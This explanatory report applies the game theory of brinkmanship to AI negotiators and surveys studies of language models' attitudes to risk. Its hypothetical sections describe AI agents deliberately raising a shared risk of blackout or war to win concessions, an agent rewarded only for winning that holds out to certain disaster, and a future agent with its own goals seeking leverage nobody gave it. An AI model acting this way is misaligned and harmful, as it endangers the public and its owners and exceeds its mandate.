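# Brinkmanship by AI negotiators: raising a shared risk of disaster to win concessions

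## What is brinkmanship, and what would an AI need in order to practise it?

Brinkmanship is deliberately raising a risk of disaster that all sides share to make another side concede. The word probably dates from 1956, when the American politician Adlai Stevenson used it to attack the foreign policy of Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Dulles had described getting to the verge of war without getting into one as a necessary art. Most of the theory comes from the Cold War and most examples are nuclear, but unions and employers also practise brinkmanship with strikes, as do the parties to some large lawsuits.

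An AI negotiator is an AI agent that bargains or manages a dispute and can take actions that change the risk to everyone involved. In principle, it could practise brinkmanship too. Whether it would depends partly on the machine and partly on what brinkmanship requires of anyone. Oddly, the tactic depends on the negotiator not being fully in control of what happens next.

### The threat nobody believes

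Some statements that sound like threats only report the speaker's incentives. For example, a shopkeeper who says he will cut his prices if a rival does would want to do so even if he had said nothing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) set out to explain threats that the threatener would not want to carry out, either before or after the other side acts. Examples include a union threatening a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour and a government threatening nuclear war over a small piece of territory. If such a threat works, the threatener gains and never has to act. If it fails, carrying it out brings only loss. The other side can work this out in advance, so the threat lacks credibility.

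One remedy is commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own option to back down later. Schelling's examples include a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, which leaves the other driver to prevent the collision, and a negotiator who hands the whole matter to an agent who is paid according to whether he carries out the threat and bears none of the further costs. A software agent would suit that role well.

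But full commitment to mutual destruction is a terrible choice. In *We haven't got but one more day*, a game-theoretic study of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) point out that the opponent may defy the threat, or may comply and the threatened act may still happen by mistake. If neither were possible, no threat would be too large, because the threatened act would never happen. Because both are possible, a sensible threatener looks for the smallest threat that will work. Nuclear war can't be scaled down, but a threatener can make the threat smaller by threatening only a chance of war.

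A threatener who says "I may do it" admits, as Schelling observes, that the choice is still his, so the opponent will guess that he will choose to live when the moment comes. He can instead make what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. He starts a process that could end in disaster whatever he then prefers, because of a false alarm, a garbled order, an ally who acts on his own or a machine failure. A man in a rowing boat will not convince the other passenger to row by threatening to drown them both, but he can by rocking the boat so that it might tip over.

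Schelling therefore pictures two people roped together on a mountainside, where the brink is a curved slope. The slope gets steeper toward the chasm, the footing is irregular, and nobody can say exactly how much each step down raises the chance of a fall. Whoever steps onto it may slip despite his best efforts and drag the other with him, so the other has a reason to give way even if he believes that neither of them wants to die. If the brink were a sharp edge with firm ground right up to it, neither could frighten the other by walking to the edge, since he would still have to decide to jump.

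### Chicken, one step at a time

Game theorists often describe such confrontations with Chicken, a two-player game in which each player wants the other to yield, but both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. In the version below, each cell lists the payoff to the driver choosing the row, then the payoff to the driver choosing the column. The numbers show only how each driver ranks the outcomes.

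| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **You go straight** | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

If you are sure what the other driver will do, you should do the opposite. If you are unsure, then with these numbers swerving is the better choice once the chance that he goes straight exceeds one in a thousand. A driver can therefore gain an advantage by visibly throwing away his steering wheel, because this convinces the other driver that he will go straight.

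In ordinary Chicken, the risk can't rise gradually, because each driver chooses once and the crash is either certain or impossible. Dixit and colleagues extend the game over thirteen steps, one for each day of the Cuban crisis. At each step, each side either concedes, which ends the game, or defies. If both defy, there is some chance of catastrophe. If it doesn't happen, they move to the next step, where the chance is higher, and at the last step it is certain. Small daily risks add up quickly. If the chance of disaster rises by one percentage point a day, from 1 per cent on the first day to 5 per cent on the fifth, two sides that both hold out for all five days run a total risk of about 14 per cent.

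The stretched game also includes resolve, the highest risk of disaster a party will run before it concedes. Dixit and colleagues assume that each side knows how bad the catastrophe would be for itself but not how bad it would be for the other. The side with the most to fear concedes early, so each day without a concession is evidence that the opponent is resolute. But the danger of waiting to find out how resolute keeps rising. Some opponents never concede, because they would rather have the catastrophe than lose.

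Dixit and colleagues' model takes the daily risks as given, so the players can only stay in or get out. In the ideal version of the tactic, which they describe as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control", the threatener sets the odds of disaster but leaves the outcome to chance. They drop the assumption that the threatener controls the odds because the evidence from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis is against it. President Kennedy had imposed a naval blockade to make the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. On their account, a plain threat of nuclear war could not have compelled the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, because Kennedy could not have tolerated carrying it out. The blockade created a risk of war instead, and that risk soon had sources that neither leader controlled. The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, although the Secretary of Defense had explicitly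 asked for gentler ones. A Soviet officer in Cuba read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and shot down an American spy plane. The crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo.

On the day the blockade began, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young member of one of the American working groups, put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He later concluded that his seniors had been right, because he had not known how much control they were losing. Nobody can check these estimates, but they came from the same side and differed by a factor of at least twenty, so probably no one was setting the odds with much precision.

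### A case with no weapons in it

Brinkmanship does not require missiles. Suppose two neighbouring electricity grids share one alternating-current network, and an AI agent controls the emergency batteries of each. A large power station fails, and the frequency begins to fall across both grids. Either agent can steady it by discharging its batteries, which costs its owner, say, a million dollars. If neither does, a blackout across both grids becomes likelier by the minute, which would cost each owner far more. Agent A holds its reserve back and lets agent B see that it is doing so. A has only withheld a stabilising action, without attacking anything, and if B would rather pay than wait, A's owner saves a million dollars.

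This is brinkmanship because the blackout would be a shared disaster, worse for every party than conceding. If A instead threatened to cut a line that serves only B's customers, that would be blackmail. A would lose little by carrying out the threat, so Schelling's puzzle of how to make a suicidal threat believable would not arise, and B would only have to judge whether A follows through on its threats.

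A bluff is different again. A might report that its batteries were empty when they were full, and plan to discharge them at the last safe moment. The danger B perceived would then rest on a falsehood, and it would vanish if B saw the true reading. In brinkmanship the danger is real whatever anyone says about it. One consequence is that calling it proves less. An opponent who calls a bluff and finds nothing behind it has learned something, whereas an opponent who ignores a real risk for ten minutes and gets away with it has learned about as much as somebody who survives one round of Russian roulette. (The two can mix, of course. A could run a real risk and lie about how long it meant to go on.)

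It also matters whether A is threatening B to prevent an action (deterrence) or to bring one about (compellence). Schelling explains the difference with cars. If I park across your path, I have nothing more to do, and you decide whether to collide. If you want me to move, you have to arrange things so that you will hit me unless I do, which is harder. Compellence therefore often means starting the punishment at once and stopping it when the other side complies. A is trying to make B discharge its batteries, which is compellence, so A faces the risk from the first minute.

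Schelling illustrates what this requires with a story about a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He cannot make the threat without beginning to carry it out, so the speed has to be dangerous enough to frighten the hitchhiker but safe enough for the driver to endure until the hitchhiker complies. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to leave the road at sixty, the driver could not raise the risk gradually. The same would be true of the grid if the network failed at one exact frequency and never above it, and both agents could measure the frequency perfectly and respond in time. Machines that measure and act precisely may therefore have less use for brinkmanship in some settings than muddled governments do, unless the world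 they act on stays unpredictable or somebody deliberately adds an element of chance.

### Three kinds of machine

Brinkmanship requires a way to raise the shared risk, a willingness to bear that risk for a while, and an opponent who notices the risk and believes in it. How much risk is worth bearing depends on the critical risk, the probability of disaster at which standing firm and conceding are equally good. The opponent has to notice the risk to be pressured by it. Schelling remarks that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Similarly, if agent B received no data about A's batteries, A could hold them back and raise the risk of a blackout just as much without putting any pressure on B.

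How these needs apply to an AI depends on what kind of machine it is. The simplest is a fixed rule that carries out a threat on behalf of a human leader, such as a system that would launch missiles automatically after an attack. For the grid, the rule might be to release nothing until the neighbour has released its own reserve. Schelling imagined a purer case, a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with odds both sides know, and starts a war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner cannot stop it, and it runs until the opponent complies. Only the person who switches it on has to be willing to take the risk, and only at that moment, because he cannot back out later. Schelling thought that the more automatic the mechanism, the less reason an opponent would have to stall and test its owner's intentions. However, the opponent has to know about the mechanism in time. In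 the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet side builds a doomsday machine but plans to announce it a few days later, which turns out to be too late.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on a lot of text, reads a description of the situation and chooses the next move. It can raise the risk through any system its operators have connected it to, and through anything it can reach from there. Its willingness to do so is harder to define, because it is not obvious that a blackout harms the agent, whereas its owner and the customers bear the loss. For practical purposes, its resolve is how high it lets the risk rise before it concedes, which an experimenter can measure without settling whether the model fears anything.

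Brinkmanship also requires the agent to raise the risk in order to win a concession. An agent that raises the risk by mistake, or that escalates whatever the other side does, may be just as dangerous, but it is not practising brinkmanship. Schelling notes that a threat deters only if it carries an implied promise of no harm to those who comply. The signs of brinkmanship are therefore that the agent ties the risk to a demand, makes sure the other side can see it, and lowers the risk once it has the concession.

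The remaining case is a future agent with goals of its own, which would use the concession for itself rather than for an operator. Like Kennedy, and unlike the black box, it would have something to win and something to lose, and would have to decide every day whether to go on. It might also look for means of pressure that nobody had given it. Whether it would need Schelling's trick depends on how much the disaster would harm it. An agent that could keep running through a blackout, with its goals intact, would hardly share the risk. Its position would be closer to the blackmailer's, and people would have less reason to doubt its threats.

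## When does raising a shared risk pay?

Brinkmanship works when the other side reaches its limit for risk first. That limit depends on what each outcome would cost. Suppose a blackout would cost each grid's owner $10 million. Discharging the batteries would cost A's owner $1 million and B's owner $500,000. An owner pays nothing if the neighbour discharges instead.

### The critical risk

Let v be what a party gains by winning rather than conceding, c what it loses if disaster strikes rather than conceding, and p the probability of disaster if it stands firm. Assume that the other side will yield unless disaster comes first. Standing firm is then worth (1 − p)v − pc on average, and conceding is worth zero. So standing firm is better as long as

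p < v / (v + c)

and the right-hand side is the critical risk. In units of 100,000 dollars, A has v = 10 and c = 90, so its critical risk is 10 per cent. B has v = 5 and c = 95, which gives 5 per cent. Between those two figures A still does better by waiting, while B does better by paying. A therefore wins by pushing the risk of a blackout just past 5 per cent, if both know the numbers.

The sum v + c is the difference in payoff between victory and disaster, 10 million dollars for either owner, and the critical risk is the share of that sum that a concession would cost. A party can therefore raise its own critical risk by making concession more painful. If A's owner had sworn in public never to pay, and would lose another million in business by going back on it, v would rise to 20, c would fall to 80, and the critical risk would double to 20 per cent. Putting up a forfeit like this is one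 of four techniques that Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists for making a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The others are binding oneself irrevocably, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational (or, as with Hitler, being irrational). A government in a crisis would have to estimate v and c. Ellsberg calls successful blackmail an art because payoffs and risks are subjective estimates.

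In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) used "critical risk" for a different decision, whether to launch a nuclear attack or wait. It meant the probability of being attacked at which a government would find the two options equally good. In brinkmanship, a party with a low critical risk gives in early, but in Ellsberg's case a low critical risk was dangerous because even an ambiguous warning could make striking first look sensible. Governments in a nuclear crisis face both decisions at once, so raising the risk to win a concession might frighten the opponent into attacking.

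### Threatening a fraction of a disaster

In a chapter on randomising promises and threats, Schelling works out what odds of a blackout A should choose if it could set them itself. Someone whose promise succeeds has to keep it, so nobody should promise more than necessary. A threat hurts the party making it when it fails, so the reason to keep it small is the chance of failure.

Suppose A threatens B with a certain blackout, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size. The message might not get through, B's batteries might be broken, or B might have already committed itself to refusing. Compared with paying, A has an 80 per cent chance of saving 1 million dollars and a 20 per cent chance of ending up 9 million worse off, which is an average loss of 1 million dollars.

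If A instead commits itself to only a 6 per cent chance of a blackout, B still complies if it can, because its critical risk is 5 per cent. A failed threat now leads to disaster only 6 per cent of the time, so on average A ends up about 690,000 dollars better off than if it paid. Any threatened chance between 5 and 44 per cent beats paying, and the best is the smallest that exceeds B's critical risk. If A expected its threats to fail more than about 69 per cent of the time, no chance high enough to make B comply would be worth threatening.

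Schelling notes that in this set-up a chance of the full punishment has the same effect as the certainty of a smaller one, such as half the fine or half the lashes. A smaller chance also helps when a threat might be carried out by accident while the other side is complying. A watchdog that is more certain to bite burglars is probably also more likely to bite innocent passers-by, so its owner has a reason not to want the fiercest dog.

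Governments don't announce lotteries, but Schelling thought that limited war could create the same kind of risk. People often described American troops in Europe as a trip wire that would set off general war if the Soviet army crossed it. Schelling suggested picturing a row of trip wires instead, each of which might set off war, with the daily probability rising as the enemy moves from one to the next. Threatening a risk of war is safer than threatening certain war if the threatener has misjudged an enemy who cannot stop, perhaps because he doesn't control his allies or commanders. A threat of certain war would then have to be carried out or abandoned, whereas carrying out a one-in-twenty threat leaves a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding it.

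Schelling acknowledges that the rule of choosing the smallest sufficient threat assumes two kinds of opponents. He compares them to burglars who steal for money, whom the right odds of punishment will deter, and burglars who steal for fun, whom no odds will deter. If opponents' limits instead vary smoothly, a bigger threat stops more of them, and A has to weigh the extra successes against the extra danger. A faces this tradeoff whenever it doesn't know B's limit.

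### When neither side knows the other's limit

If both sides knew which was more resolute, there would be no crisis, even if they didn't know exactly how resolute each was. The political scientist Robert Powell (2003) explains in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* that a state that knows it is less resolute cannot win. It can back down now, before any risk exists, or back down later if events haven't gone out of control by then, and backing down now is clearly better. In the grid example, B would discharge its batteries straight away, and A's owner would save a million dollars without raising the risk of a blackout.

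Brinkmanship crises therefore occur only when it is unclear which side is more resolute. Each side may then escalate because it expects the other to back down. Each learns about the other's limit by holding out, as in Dixit and colleagues' stretched game of Chicken, but in Powell's model the states raise the risk themselves.

Powell argues that a state that is very reluctant to raise the risk may still do so if it is even more reluctant to give in. He is replying to critics of Schelling's strategy, which the political scientist Richard Betts described as a "risk-maximizing approach". These critics have taken the evident caution of leaders in nuclear crises as evidence against the theory.

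The more resolute side doesn't always win these contests. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, Powell (1987) modelled a crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves, made without full information, between two states that could each destroy the other. In this model, the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and some states are more likely to escalate when their adversary is more resolute. Powell's (1988) follow-up, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, made each state uncertain about the other. In that model, greater resolve could make a state less likely to prevail, and could leave it worse off on average.

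Part of the intuition is that a party's choice depends on what it expects the other to do as well as on its own limit. In an example much cruder than Powell's models, suppose that the next minute carries a 2 per cent chance of a blackout and that neither agent looks further ahead. A thinks B is only 10 per cent likely to give way in that minute. Holding out therefore gives A roughly a 10 per cent chance of saving 1 million dollars and a 2 per cent chance of losing 9 million, which is a bad bet. B thinks A is 80 per cent likely to give way, so holding out is a good bet for B. A therefore gives way and pays, even though its critical risk is twice B's.

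Powell also found that reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis. Full knowledge would prevent crises altogether, but parties rarely gain it in one step, and an intermediate step can make things worse. For example, an agent that greatly overrates its neighbour's resolve will leave the neighbour alone, but a more accurate estimate might tempt it to challenge the neighbour. So an AI negotiator that is better than people at estimating an opponent's limit would not necessarily have fewer crises.

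### How small steps add up

Suppose neither agent gives way for ten rounds, and each round carries a 2 per cent chance of a blackout. The risk in each round is well below both agents' critical risks. But the chance of getting through all ten rounds is 0.98¹⁰, or about 81.7 per cent, so the chance of a blackout is about 18.3 per cent, which is above both critical risks. The cumulative risk passes B's critical risk of 5 per cent in the third round and A's of 10 per cent in the sixth.

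| Rounds at 2 per cent each | Total chance of disaster | Limit passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 per cent | None |
| 3 | 5.9 per cent | B's |
| 6 | 11.4 per cent | A's and B's |
| 10 | 18.3 per cent | A's and B's |

Both agents can do their sums correctly in every round and still hold out too long. The risk they have already survived no longer affects the choice, and if each agent believes that the other will give way in the next round, a 2 per cent risk may be worth taking. Both can make the same mistake about the other ten times in a row. If A had known at the start that the contest would last ten rounds, it should have paid at once, even if it was sure that B would give way at the end, because holding out would leave A about 830,000 dollars worse off on average than paying. An owner who asks only whether the agent's next step is safe enough will not notice how the risk adds up over the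 contest.

Slower risks add up in the same way. In *Rethinking National Security*, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman assumes a one-in-500 chance of a third world war each year. Over the roughly 80-year life expectancy of a child born today, that comes to nearly one in six.

The danger accumulates over time, so a conflict's length matters as well as its violence. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a conventional war between nuclear powers that can end in victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies take longer to reach a victory, which leaves more time for accidents. In Schram's formula, if an even contest has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, the chance falls to just under 2 per cent when one side is 90 per cent likely to win. A state that fears escalation may therefore use more force to finish sooner.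 Schram thinks this may help explain the Soviet repression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) assumes that using more military power creates more risk. In its model, a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. The two models reach different conclusions because force can make each day of a conflict more dangerous but also shorten it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the conflict. Schram adds that greater nuclear risk can make a challenger less willing to attack but also make a defender less willing to fight back. The defender may then need larger conventional forces to keep its deterrent credible.

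### Has it worked between states?

Nuclear crises ought to be the best test of the theory, but there have been few of them and scholars interpret them differently. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the evidence on the Cuban missile crisis and concluded, as Powell quotes him, that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side deciding in cold blood to start one, that they accepted some risk of it, and that they consciously manipulated the risk to affect Soviet options. This is close to what the theory describes, but it is only one crisis.

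In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with the nuclear advantage was more likely to prevail. He explains this with the brinkmanship model: a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one. In this report's terms, such a state has a smaller c and so a higher critical risk.

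Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann came close to the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state to do something, and found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than the rest. In their view, compellence works when the threatener can seize what is in dispute or can punish the target without much harm to itself, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. They think nuclear weapons help a state defend itself, but they found little evidence that the weapons also help it coerce others.

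Neither count tests brinkmanship very directly. Many of the targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study had no nuclear weapons, so the disaster would not have been shared in the way Schelling's argument requires. And if Powell is right that the weaker side gives way at once when the balance of resolve is clear, the easiest successes never become crises, and a count of crises will miss them. That prediction also makes his theory harder to refute. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result does cast doubt on a looser idea that people easily take from the Cold War, that being able to cause a catastrophe gives general bargaining power. An AI negotiator with access to something dangerous might not gain much bargaining power from it either.

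Some scholars doubt that raising a shared risk has much effect. In Hymans, Pauly and colleagues' *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), a published roundtable, the political scientist Joshua Rovner suggests that threats that raise this risk may neither produce leverage nor cause escalation. Janice Gross Stein, another contributor, discusses the war in Ukraine, where the United States neither answered Russia's nuclear threats in kind nor gave in to them, but warned that a tactical nuclear strike would bring a severe conventional response. *Threading the Needle* (2025) gives a different account of when coercion works against nuclear-armed states, arguing that a challenger needs, among other things, a conventional option that can succeed without escalating further than it wants. On this view, the pressure comes from the prospect of a limited conventional success, and the added risk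 is a drawback the challenger has to manage.

Trachtenberg also challenged the idea that leaders lose control. As Hymans and colleagues recount, he argued that the theory of inadvertent war depends to an extraordinary degree on one reading of July 1914, in which military timetables overwhelmed the statesmen. He found very little evidence for that reading. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of stressful negotiation and decided to let events take their course, which Trachtenberg calls "an abdication of control". Other historians contest this interpretation, and July 1914 is only one case. But if Trachtenberg is right, the element of chance in Schelling's theory may depend mainly on what an exhausted official decides.

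Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, whose article prompted the roundtable, think the theory can survive this. They list three sources of risk in a nuclear crisis: accidents, leaders who lose control of themselves, and leaders who lose control of others. Even after an accident, somebody has to decide how to respond. But neither side can be sure how the other's leader will react, because people under stress differ a great deal in how well they handle fear and anger. On the Soviet submarine near Cuba, for example, the danger was real but depended on what a few crew members would choose to do.

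If much of the chance in Schelling's threat comes from people, then replacing them with machines would change p and the other quantities in the calculation. Operators could set v by telling an agent how much winning is worth. The effective c might be smaller for an agent that the disaster wouldn't harm. The agent might judge its opponent more accurately than a person would, or make mistakes that no person would make. It might control p so precisely that it leaves almost nothing to chance. It might also control p poorly, for example by going through ten rounds before its owner notices the first.

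## Would a machine keep its nerve better than a person?

A machine that can't panic isn't necessarily willing to accept more risk in brinkmanship. "Coolness" could mean that a negotiator feels no fear or fatigue, that its judgement stays steady as the risk rises, or that it considers disaster less bad. Only the last raises the critical risk, v / (v + c), because it makes c smaller. The first two prevent mistakes, which could lead a negotiator to take too much risk or too little.

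Suppose a human operator replaces agent A in the grid dispute, where the critical risk is 10 per cent, and B will yield unless the blackout comes first. A frightened operator who pays when the risk reaches 4 per cent does 600,000 dollars worse on average than by holding out. An angry operator who is still holding out at 20 per cent does 1 million dollars worse on average than by paying. A calm operator gives way at 10 per cent, so calm would make the frightened operator hold out longer and the angry one give way sooner.

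Now suppose that A is a machine that counts a blackout as a loss of 5 million dollars, although it would cost the owner 10 million. Its critical risk is 20 per cent, so it holds out exactly as long as the angry operator, without making a mistake by its own accounting. The operator might choose differently after an hour's rest, but the machine wouldn't. A better estimate of the risk wouldn't help either, because the machine would still undervalue the loss.

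### Where the chance comes from when people decide

Theorists after Schelling mostly assumed that a shared risk is real only if leaders lose control of the decision. Because people still have to decide what to do after an accident, Pauly and McDermott replace Schelling's slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and must choose whether to climb back up or jump.

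Much of the uncertainty comes from a human leader's state of mind. Anger makes people take more risks and expect to win, while fear makes them pessimistic and cautious. Leaders tend to overrate their control over events. They also overrate how united the other side is, so they may mistake a local commander's stray shot for government policy. And people want revenge even when it gains them nothing. The same incident could therefore make one leader retreat and another attack.

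This is a theory with historical illustrations, and its authors limit it to crises between states that can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that leaders are not typical members of the public, but they think the way people become leaders selects for traits such as narcissism, which would make the problem worse.

Pauly and McDermott use the example of President Nixon to show how hard it is to fake this kind of chance. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think that he might do anything when angry, even use nuclear weapons. He sent eighteen nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace and told his adviser Henry Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control. The North Vietnamese thought he was a calculating man trying to look unpredictable, and they could see that he was withdrawing his troops. Pauly and McDermott add that real madness might not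 have worked either, because a target has no reason to comply with somebody who may attack anyway. The threatener needs enough self-control to stop if the target concedes, but not so much that the target feels safe refusing.

### What is left to chance if the negotiator is perfectly cool?

An agent that everyone knows to be calm, accurate and in full control seems to fail the second half of that requirement. Powell made a similar point about rational leaders in an early article that Pauly and McDermott quote, writing that if the irrational act is implausible, "there is nothing to be left to chance". Such an agent could still threaten to do something it would prefer to do anyway, but it would need a source of risk outside its own judgement to practise brinkmanship.

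A machine could use one of the sources of risk that Schelling described, such as unreliable machinery, an independent ally or a roulette wheel. Against a human opponent, it could also rely on that person's temper to create the danger. But this also helps the human, because a machine that calculates correctly has to allow for the chance that a frightened or furious person will do something disastrous, and may give way.

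Kenneth Payne's 2019 essay *AI Arms and Influence* uses the example of a concept for a self-driving car with cartoon eyes. If pedestrians knew that the car would always stop, they would step out in front of it whenever they liked. The eyes make them imagine that the car has a mind, so they are less sure what it will do. Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then imagines a military system that can escalate a confrontation by itself, which he calls a "Universal Schelling Machine". An owner who switches it on and cannot intervene afterwards has made a threat that leaves something to chance, because modern AI is so opaque that nobody knows how far the machine will go. Once it is running, though, an opponent can no longer change its course by putting pressure on the owner, just as a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel cannot be pressured into swerving.

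Payne also thinks it is unclear when such a machine would back down, since it isn't fearful in the way people are. But a lack of fear alone doesn't make that point unclear. A fearless agent with a critical risk of 10 per cent still concedes at 10 per cent if it can estimate the risk and has authority to concede. It holds out much longer only if its c is low, its v is high or its reasoning is bad. The machine's opacity also adds less chance than it seems to, because people can learn to predict an opaque system by testing it, without understanding how it works.

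Others doubt that "cool" is the right description. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, commented on war games that Payne later ran with language models. He suggested that the problem may go beyond missing emotions: "AI models may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them" (quoted in Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, 2026). An agent could accurately describe the deaths a nuclear war would cause and then choose as if those deaths were a few lost points. Its c would then be wrong, however steady its reasoning. The same misunderstanding could presumably also make an agent too cautious.

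### What would an AI lose?

The answer depends on what the agent is trying to achieve, and the case for this rests mostly on reasoning about v and c, not on experiments. When an agent acts for an owner, its instructions and training determine c. In the worst case, an operator rewards the agent only for winning concessions. Giving in then counts as failure just as a blackout does, so c is zero and the critical risk is 100 per cent. The agent has nothing to lose by holding out until disaster is certain, although its owner has a great deal to lose.

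A future agent with goals of its own might have a low c for other reasons. Unlike a person, it could be restarted from a copy stored in another country if the running program were destroyed. If it didn't value its own survival, destruction would matter to it only to the extent that it interfered with its other goals.

An agent that its operators will replace next month also has little to lose if a disaster switches it off sooner. But it may have little to gain by winning, and if v and c both halve, the critical risk stays the same. A short horizon raises the critical risk only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the prize. This could easily happen, because the benefit of a concession often comes at once, while the damage from a disaster takes months to appear. Suppose A cares only about this quarter's accounts, which would show all of the 1 million dollars it could save but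 only 3 million of the 10 million that a blackout would cost. Its critical risk then rises from 10 to 33 per cent.

An AI agent's stored copies still depend on people, however. They cannot run without electricity, working chips and somebody to repair the machines, so they protect the agent best against disasters that spare the data centres. A regional blackout might do it almost no harm, whereas a nuclear war could destroy every copy or leave the surviving ones on drives that nobody can power. Until machines can maintain their own infrastructure, the largest disasters would probably harm them as well as people.

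Goals that include human welfare also raise c. If a blackout would cost customers another 90 million dollars, and A counted their losses as heavily as its owner's, its critical risk would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But these goals don't guarantee an early concession, because they can raise v too. A would have more reason to hold out if it thought that discharging its batteries would leave a hospital without backup power.

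### Measured attitudes to risk

In brinkmanship, a negotiator chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble. Paying costs A's owner 1 million dollars for certain, while holding out costs either nothing or 10 million. One could also say that paying keeps 9 million of the 10 million at stake, while holding out keeps either all of it or none. A steady negotiator would make the same choice under both descriptions.

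According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. A person who sees a concession as a loss may therefore hold out past the point where conceding is better.

Some language models are very sensitive to whether a choice is worded in terms of gains or losses. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models choices such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Other versions described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. The models made 11,519 choices, without a separate reasoning step. When given no further information, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. Llama 4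 Maverick's rate of choosing it fell from 84 per cent to 5 per cent.

Letting the models read about the options first usually narrowed the gap. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 after it read four cards of information, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which may explain part of the improvement. A group of 198 students showed a gap of 19 points when they had read at most one card, though their results are only loosely comparable with the models'.

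*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested five models in scenarios closer to a crisis. Each scenario offered a safe option, a moderate gamble and a long shot, all with the same expected value. The 2,550 decisions include those from a control experiment. The table gives the percentage of choices that were for either of the two riskier options.

| Scenario | Loss wording | Gain wording |
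|---|---|---|
| Border dispute | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| Same dispute in French | 75.2 | 60.0 |
| Maritime crisis | 75.8 | 45.4 |
| Trade route | 12.0 | 17.9 |
| Championship game | 92.0 | 11.2 |
| Business merger | 34.4 | 37.6 |
| Career change | 12.0 | 56.8 |

The results for the border dispute and the maritime crisis fit prospect theory, but the career change showed the opposite pattern. Translating the border dispute into French nearly doubled the share of risky choices under the gain wording, which is hard to explain by a fixed attitude to risk. When the models chose the risky course in the military stories, they nearly always matched the opponent's move and seldom escalated.

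However, Payne's stories sometimes change the situation as well as the wording. In the championship game, with two minutes left, the team is level in one version and 15 points behind in the other. A team that far behind has good reason to gamble, while a level team needs only a small lead, so the largest effect in the table may partly reflect sensible decisions rather than the wording.

The effect disappeared when Payne removed the stories and gave two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, the bare mathematics. This may help explain why *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave 20 models and 360 people simple gambles over money, found much steadier behaviour in some models. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, came close to maximising the average payoff and barely reacted to gain and loss wording or to the order of the options. Conversational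 models reacted strongly to both, and more strongly than people did to the gain and loss wording. Yet in Payne's border dispute, o3 and a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 still took more risks under the loss wording, so training in mathematics may steady a model only when the choice looks like a mathematics problem.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of past payoffs. This greatly changed the choices of the conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models, but had less effect on the leading reasoning models. The result matters for brinkmanship because negotiators in a crisis aren't told the odds. After nine rounds without a blackout, agent A has only that record and perhaps some vague warnings to go on. The vague wording may be less of a problem. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), most models' measured attitudes to risk stayed fairly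 stable when verbal probabilities replaced numerical ones, though some small models became erratic.

Newer models seem steadier still. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the certain payment that each model treated as equally good. For OpenAI's full-size models it rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed their answers when the researchers rewrote the question. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its answers varied most. (The paper's text calls it the most stable of the four, but the scores measure spread, so a higher score means less stability.)

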